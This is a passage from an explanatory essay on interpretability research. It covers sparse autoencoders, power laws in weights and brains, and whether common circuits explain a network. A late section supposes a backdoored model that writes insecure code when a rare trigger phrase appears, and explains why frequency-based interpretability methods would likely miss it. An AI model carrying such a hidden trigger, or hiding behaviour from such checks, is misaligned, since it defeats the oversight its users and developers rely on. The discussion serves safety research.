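Wild and Anderson trained a second model whose layers had only as many neurons as the first model had used. In one such pair, the larger model's first layer used 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons (23 per cent), and the smaller model's first layer used 1,364 of its 7,455 (18 per cent). The smaller model performed substantially worse, so the unused neurons weren't simply capacity that the task didn't need. The amount of concentration depends on how the network is trained, as well as on its activation function and size. Lowering the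 learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) from 0.003 to 0.001 raised the share of first-layer neurons in use from 13 to 37 per cent.

### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful latents even in random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the models' activations. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which tokens activated the latent. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They were close to useless in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the method wasn't finding patterns in noise.

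The latents in random networks were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models, where latents tended to respond to one token or a few. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had found that descriptions of latents scored much better for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. This agrees with the wider gap in the smallest Pythia models.

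Random weights can preserve sparse structure because a matrix only changes the directions in which a network stores its features. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z hasn't changed, so each feature is active exactly as often as before. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and their small experiments support both possibilities.

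The power laws fitted to latents in language models may not result from training. Latents for single tokens inherit the Zipf-like frequencies of words, so even a random network could have a near-Zipf distribution of latents. To show that training produces the distribution, researchers would need to compare fits for the same model before and after training, using the same kind of autoencoder.

The autoencoder is another source of doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts keep their random starting values. An autoencoder whose decoder could move only slightly from those values rebuilt activations about as well as a fully trained one. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary matches units the network uses, or that the frequencies of its latents describe such units.

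### Power laws in weight matrices

The most developed claim of generality concerns weights. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from fitting noise in its training data, and they argue that training does this by itself and leaves a trace in the weights. For a weight matrix W with N rows, they calculate

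X = WᵀW / N

The eigenvalues of X show how strongly W stretches vectors along different directions. For a square matrix of independent random weights with variance 1, they lie between 0 and about 4, following a curve called the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. A well-trained matrix instead has a tail of much larger eigenvalues, as *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (2024) explains, and Martin and Mahoney describe this tail as a power law:

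density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^−α

They choose the cut-off and estimate α with the procedure Clauset and colleagues recommend. Here α is a density exponent, so the tail exponent a is α − 1. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports such tails in nearly all large pretrained networks and calls the pattern universal.

Weight spectra therefore pass the comparison with random matrices better than latents do. But their heavy tails don't mean strong concentration. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* reports an average α of about 3.87 for GPT-2. If the tail were a Pareto distribution with that exponent, the largest 20 per cent of its eigenvalues would account for only 35 per cent of its total, far from an 80/20 split.

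The individual weights need not have a heavy tail at all. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares ways in which this could come about. A small example shows why it is possible:

| Weight matrix | Size of every weight | Eigenvalues of X |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 2 and 0 |

The spectrum of a matrix depends on how its weights line up with one another, so two matrices whose weights all have size 1 can have different spectra. If the columns are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal, but if the columns are identical, one eigenvalue accounts for the entire sum. In a large matrix, each weight is a sum of small contributions from many directions. If no single direction dominates, the weights roughly follow a bell curve, even when the strengths of the directions follow a power law.

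A heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't show that a few circuits dominate. A direction usually involves every neuron in the layer, so a large eigenvalue doesn't identify particular neurons. A direction's effect also depends on the layer's inputs, and is zero if they have no component along it. Nor do directions correspond one-to-one with circuits, since a circuit can use many directions and share them with other circuits.

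### Does the spectrum reveal how well a network learned?

Martin and Mahoney predict that better networks have smaller values of α. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of published models without using any training or test data. Their main measure multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results:

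weighted alpha = average over layers of α × log λ_max

Among models of similar design, those with lower α tended to be more accurate. But in VGG, an older family of image models, the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue predicted accuracy even better, and it doesn't require a power law. Martin and colleagues found a stronger case for α in poorly trained models, where simple measures of weight size can be misleading.

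*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* directly tests whether the exponent α matters. The researchers trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent, then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. Resetting any one of three middle layers lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but often moved α far outside the range of 2 to 6 that the theory associates with good training. When a layer was instead replaced with new random weights, α sometimes stayed near 5, within that range, even though accuracy fell to chance.

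The same researchers separated each matrix into directions and the strength of each direction. Training only the strengths gave an accuracy of 37 per cent. When they made all the strengths equal and trained only the directions, the networks still learned the task well, and training the strengths too added just 2.4 to 3.2 points. A spectrum with equal strengths has no concentration, so learning doesn't always require a heavy-tailed spectrum. Digit recognition is an easy task, though, and the result may not hold for language.

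The power law is also in doubt. Comparisons with other distributions were mostly inconclusive in larger models, but in the digit networks, where the researchers could pool 51,200 eigenvalues for most layers, a lognormal fitted significantly better than a power law in every layer.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, defend the link to quality with a measure derived from probability theory. It uses only the final layer's weights. With the best choice of its one adjustable setting, it is

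score = ½ log(arithmetic mean of eigenvalues / geometric mean of eigenvalues) + constant

For eigenvalues of 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 and the geometric mean is 2, so the first term is 0.11. For eigenvalues of 1 and 100, it is 0.81. The score predicted the accuracy of image models and of language models from the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families.

In their theory a lower score is better, and the score is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Concentration in itself therefore doesn't improve the score, although Wilson and colleagues find an optimal heaviness within the family of distributions they fit. Their results are compatible with the digit experiments, because a property of the weights can vary with quality among normally trained models even if changing that property directly has little effect.

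### Firing rates and synapses in brains

Brain activity is also strongly skewed. György Buzsáki and Kenji Mizuseki's review *The log-dynamic brain* (2014) concludes that many quantities in the brain, including neurons' firing rates and the strengths of synapses, have roughly lognormal distributions. These differ in shape from the power laws reported for latents.

Sen Song, Per Jesper Sjöström and colleagues (2005) recorded from up to four neurons at once in slices of rat visual cortex, making one fire and measuring the voltage change in the others. The strongest 17 per cent of connections supplied half of the total strength. If the strengths followed a lognormal distribution with that property, the strongest 46 per cent or so would supply 80 per cent of the total. That is much less concentrated than the firing in OPT-30B, where 17 per cent of the neurons supply 80 per cent of activations.

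Busy neurons in the brain also tend to stay busy. Mizuseki and Buzsáki (2013) recorded from the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in rats, and found that neurons' firing rates were correlated between waking and sleep and between different environments. This resembles the stable hot neurons in some language models. But these recordings measure activity, and don't show what the animal would lose without its busiest cells. Electrodes also detect neurons by their spikes, so they can miss cells that almost never fire. Leaving these cells out changes the top share, as it does with dead neurons in a network.

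Alex Roxin and colleagues (2011) offer a simple explanation of how lognormal firing rates can arise that requires neither learning nor a skewed set of tasks. A neuron adds up many inputs, so the totals for different neurons roughly follow a bell curve. If the firing rate grows approximately exponentially with the total, the rates follow a lognormal distribution.

### Variance in the visual cortex

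A different power law describes how groups of neurons respond together. Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) showed each mouse 2,800 natural images twice while recording about 10,000 neurons at a time in its visual cortex, using a fluorescent signal that increases when a neuron fires. They then looked for the principal components, which are the directions along which the population's responses varied most from image to image. They found these directions from the first showing and measured the variance along them using both showings, because random noise doesn't repeat and so cancels out on average.

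The variance along the n-th component fell approximately as 1/n, with an exponent of about 1.04. If it fell exactly as 1/n over 1,000 components, the first ten would account for 39 per cent of the variance. The exponent stayed close to 1 even after the power law was removed from the spatial statistics of the images, so the power law in the brain's responses didn't simply come from the images.

Stringer and colleagues proposed that the exponent reflects a compromise. A slow decline in variance lets the population represent many details, but if the decline is too slow, tiny changes in an image cause large changes in the response. For images that vary along d dimensions, they proved that a smooth response requires an exponent above 1 + 2/d. The limit is 1.5 for four dimensions and close to 1 for natural images, which vary along many more. When they showed mice simpler sets of images, the variance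 fell faster, as the theory requires.

Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow later reanalysed mouse recordings with a method designed for data with more neurons than trials. They found that two joined power laws fitted better than one, with variance falling more steeply among the later components. On their account, the early components hold substantially more of the variance than the original 1/n law implied.

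Artificial networks don't necessarily develop the same spectrum. In *On 1/n Neural Representation and Robustness*, Josue Nassar and colleagues (2020) added a term to the training objective to make networks' activations follow the 1/n law, which would have been unnecessary if ordinary training always led to 1/n. The added term made the networks harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to images.

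In both brains and networks, an activation spectrum, like effective rank, describes directions in activation space rather than single neurons. The spectrum can therefore be steep even when all neurons are equally active.

### One cause or many?

The reported power laws are easier to compare as rank exponents:

| What researchers ranked | Rank exponent | What is known without learning |
|---|---|---|
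| Positions in Connect Four and Pentago | 0.8 to 1.0 | Random play gives a similar curve |
| Latents in language models | 1.00 to 1.20 | Random networks have latents for single tokens |
| Latents in an image model | 1.20 to 2.32 | No comparison with a random network |
| Large eigenvalues of weights in GPT-2 | about 0.35 | Random matrices lack the heavy tail |
| Variance in mouse visual cortex | about 1 | No comparison with an untrained brain |

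The exponents differ widely, and the rows cover different quantities. For example, the exponents for latents and for mouse cortex are both near 1, but the first describes how often a unit is active and the second describes how much responses vary along a direction. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

The strongest case for a common cause is that all these systems learn from skewed data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that weight matrices take on the heavy-tailed statistics of their training data, which would explain why similar patterns appear in networks with different designs. Skewed data can't be the whole explanation, because neurons also became sparse on random images, and mouse cortex kept its power-law exponent when the images' own power law was removed.

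Training can also create heavy tails by itself. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that they can arise in a network's weights when random fluctuations during training multiply the weights instead of just adding to them. It notes that heavy-tailed spectra could come from heavy-tailed weights, from correlations between weights, or from both. Martin and colleagues list several possible mechanisms and say it isn't clear that any one of them accounts for every case.

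Repeated multiplication is enough to produce a strong skew. If many connections start with a strength of 1, and chance multiplies each one by either 1.25 or 0.8 twenty times, the result is close to a lognormal, and about a sixth of the connections hold half of the total strength. That nearly matches the 17 per cent measured in rat cortex, even though the example involves no learning. Since branching games, repeated multiplication and exponential responses can all produce skewed distributions, the general resemblance is more likely to be a coincidence than the result of a single law of learning.

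Experiments that change one possible cause at a time could settle more than further curve fitting. Neumann and Gros made Connect Four programs choose moves less randomly, which steepened the tail of the distribution of positions. The relation between network size and playing strength also changed, but not by the proportional amount the quantization model predicts. However, they changed only how trained networks chose their moves, so the experiment can't show how skewed data shape a network during training. They also cite a chess study in which transformers solved puzzles better when trained on positions sampled equally often than when trained on the natural, Zipf-like mixture. Comparing how often each neuron fires in two such networks, on the same test positions, would show how much of the concentration comes from the data.

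## Would understanding the most-used circuits explain the network?

So far, there is little evidence that researchers could explain most of what a network does by studying its few most-used circuits. When researchers keep only the parts of a language model that current methods identify as important, its predictions look only slightly worse on average, but they are only about as good as the full model's were after a tenth of its training. The most-used mechanisms also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for safety.

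### How much ability survives

One way to test an explanation is to run the network with only the parts it identifies and measure how much the loss rises. A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, convert it into the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. In the GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier, using their 16-million-latent autoencoder to replace the residual stream at just one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network, raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

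Bushnaq and colleagues call this measure pretraining compute recovered. They applied it to their VPD decomposition of a small language model by finding the point in the original model's training at which its loss equalled the reconstruction's. A score of 10 per cent means that the reconstruction predicts text as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
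|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Every row except the first leaves out Δ, the small part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents don't account for. The row that scores 82.4 per cent keeps every subcomponent, so it shows only that they nearly add up to the original weights. With random masks, the supposedly unneeded subcomponents still run at half strength on average, so they may contribute to the score of 26.9 per cent. The fairest test is the row for importance above 0, which keeps the roughly 205 subcomponents that the model needs at an average position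 and recovers 11.8 per cent.

Even that figure overstates how well a few circuits would explain the network, because VPD chooses the 205 subcomponents separately at each position. A fixed set of the same size would probably do worse. Researchers could test this with Goodfire's released decomposition by keeping only the same, most frequently needed subcomponents at every position, but no one appears to have published such a test.

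VPD's scores look good beside the 10 per cent for GPT-4, since VPD replaced nearly all of a model's weight matrices and the autoencoder replaced the activations at only one layer. But the two models differ enormously in size, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both used their training compute about equally well. If a model trains long after its progress has slowed, even a tiny rise in loss corresponds to a large share of its training compute. The method of comparison may also favour VPD, because a model stopped partway through training often predicts worse than one whose whole training schedule was designed for that amount of compute.

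### Why a small rise in loss matters

The GPT-4 reconstruction scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the rise in loss it causes with the rise from setting the same activations to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores highly. Suppose a model's loss is 2 when intact and 12 when the stream is zeroed. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 then scores 98.2 per cent, although lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2 could take most of the model's training.

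The VPD figures show the same contrast. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.83. Training lowered this to 2.71, and the reconstruction, with a loss of 2.94, keeps 97 per cent of the improvement. But the loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, and the last 88 per cent of training lowered it by only 0.23, which is also the difference in loss between the reconstruction and the trained model.

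Average loss can also hide the absence of many specific abilities. An ability that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by 0.002. A model could be missing 115 such abilities before its average loss rose by 0.23. The same rise could come from slightly worse predictions on every token, so researchers would need to measure the loss on different kinds of text to tell what a reconstruction is missing.

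### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The part of a network's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is called dark matter. If it consisted only of rare features, a large enough dictionary would capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted the linear map that best predicted an autoencoder's error from the original activation, and called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

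In the middle layers of Gemma 2, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of active latents per token was fixed. Larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues conclude that the linear error probably includes features that a larger dictionary could learn, while much of the nonlinear error may not consist of such features. When they trained new autoencoders on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error. That difference is small, so it is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the two kinds of error are distinct.

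The nonlinear error matters to the model's predictions. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. Letting more latents be active on each token reduced the nonlinear error but also makes the explanation of each token longer. In some other layers, wider dictionaries reduced the nonlinear error too.

A larger dictionary may also spend its extra latents on common features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that vary continuously, such as a position around a circle. An autoencoder can describe a circle with four latents, or more precisely with 24 that each cover a narrow arc. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and leaves a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ latents, the best use of N latents minimises

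Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

When every feature is either present or absent, an autoencoder needs only one latent per feature and learns features from most to least common. But if extra latents keep improving the description of a very common feature, adding them there can help more than using them to learn a rare feature. In one simulation where only one feature was continuous, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

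Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real language models. When they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the problem may be limited.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better account of behaviour either. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that explain less of the variance in Pythia-1.4B's activations than standard ones, but preserve its predictions better when they replace several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one point in Gemma 3 1B. Their reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the latents' separate effects wrongly predicted the direction of their combined effect. In another test, adding up separate effects ranked combinations of latents with a fidelity of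 0.59, and including interactions between pairs raised this to 0.78. So understanding each common mechanism separately may not be enough to predict what they do together.

### What do larger models add?

Studying common mechanisms could become more or less useful as models grow, depending on what larger models learn. Eric Michaud, who helped develop the quantization model, has described three possibilities. Larger models may add ever rarer mechanisms, replace existing mechanisms with better ones, or add mechanisms that are common but hard to learn.

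If larger models add rarer mechanisms, as the quantization model assumes, much of what researchers learn from a small model will remain true of a large one. But explaining a large model completely would take an enormous amount of work. In that theory, the share of use outside the n most common mechanisms falls as n^−α, so reducing that share tenfold means explaining 10^(1/α) times as many mechanisms. That is about 720 times as many if α is 0.35, and more than ten trillion times if α is 0.076. The abilities that make a large model more dangerous than a small one would also come from the rare mechanisms, which researchers would reach last if they worked in order of frequency.

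OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that fully mapping a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder on GPT-4 grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to n, so going from 16 million latents to a billion would take about 900 times as much computation. The trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have too few examples to learn from.

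If larger models instead replace their mechanisms, researchers would have to repeat much of their work for each generation, but the number of mechanisms need not grow. A new mechanism could also make a familiar behaviour dangerous, so tests on a small model would offer little reassurance. One candidate for replacement is an attention mechanism in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. The mechanism links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", but often picks an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence. The researchers suspect that a better model could do this more accurately. But the Pythia models described earlier used much the same procedure at several sizes to choose between two names, which suggests that some mechanisms carry over.

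Studying common mechanisms would work best under the third possibility, in which a large model learns a general skill that is useful on many inputs but too complicated for a small model. Such a skill could change the model's behaviour widely and abruptly, but it would be among the most-used mechanisms, where researchers would look first. A few discoveries could then explain much of the difference between two generations of models. The Connect Four networks described earlier are some evidence that difficulty matters less than this possibility assumes, since they did best on common positions that are hard to solve.

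These possibilities can all be true of different mechanisms in the same model. To find out how much each possibility contributes, researchers would need to decompose small and large models from one family, match their mechanisms and compare how often each mechanism is used. Current methods aren't reliable enough for this, because VPD finds noticeably different subcomponents when it decomposes the same model twice.

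### Rare mechanisms can be the dangerous ones

How often a network uses a mechanism is a poor guide to how much harm the mechanism could do. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the request contains a particular phrase, which occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. Even if removing the detector for this phrase raised the loss by 5 wherever the phrase occurred, the average loss would rise by only five billionths. Any method that ranks mechanisms by their average effect would put the detector near the bottom.

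Most methods would probably discard it. Its average importance would be about one in a billion, a thousandth of what VPD requires to count a subcomponent as live. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens, and a sample of that size has a 99 per cent chance of not containing the phrase.

An autoencoder may not give such a trigger its own latent, either. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when a second latent is also active. If the trigger phrase occurs only in requests for code, an optimal dictionary can't have one latent for all requests for code and another for the phrase. Dorrell also found that real autoencoders satisfy the theory's conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on less similar data.

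*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that unusual inputs take more latents to describe and often have larger reconstruction errors. A large error could warn researchers that an input is unusual, but it also means that the explanation is least complete for the inputs most likely to reveal a hidden behaviour. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts, which should help when researchers know what kind of concept they are looking for. Hidden triggers are harder to find because researchers may not know what to look for.

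Rare mechanisms can be easy to study once someone finds them. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of the emoticon subcomponents so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had limited effects on other text, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. They acknowledge that they chose this case because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

### The case for starting with common mechanisms

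A dangerous behaviour with a rare trigger still depends on common mechanisms. The model in the example needs its ordinary coding ability to write either secure or insecure code. The circuit for "her" described earlier also relies on an attention mechanism that the model uses almost constantly. Researchers need to understand that mechanism to fully trace the specialised information it carries.

But the shared attention mechanism doesn't determine what the model predicts. Removing a single specialised subcomponent from the layer 3 attention output changed the top prediction from "her" to "his". In the bracket example, removing two specialised subcomponents lowered the probability of the correct closing bracket from 55 to 5 per cent, and the model predicted other kinds of closing mark instead. Someone who understood only the shared mechanism would know how information moves forward, but couldn't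 tell which word or bracket the model would predict.

Common mechanisms are also easier to study. A million tokens of text would contain about 10,000 examples of a mechanism that is active on 1 per cent of tokens, but probably none of the trigger phrase. Some common mechanisms could matter directly for safety. If a model used the same mechanism whenever it planned several steps ahead, monitoring that mechanism might reveal a harmful plan even if no one knew the trigger. Copying is already a good candidate for this kind of study, because masking a model's retrieval heads damages its step-by-step reasoning. No one appears to have measured how often a language model plans, or whether it uses one mechanism or many to do so.
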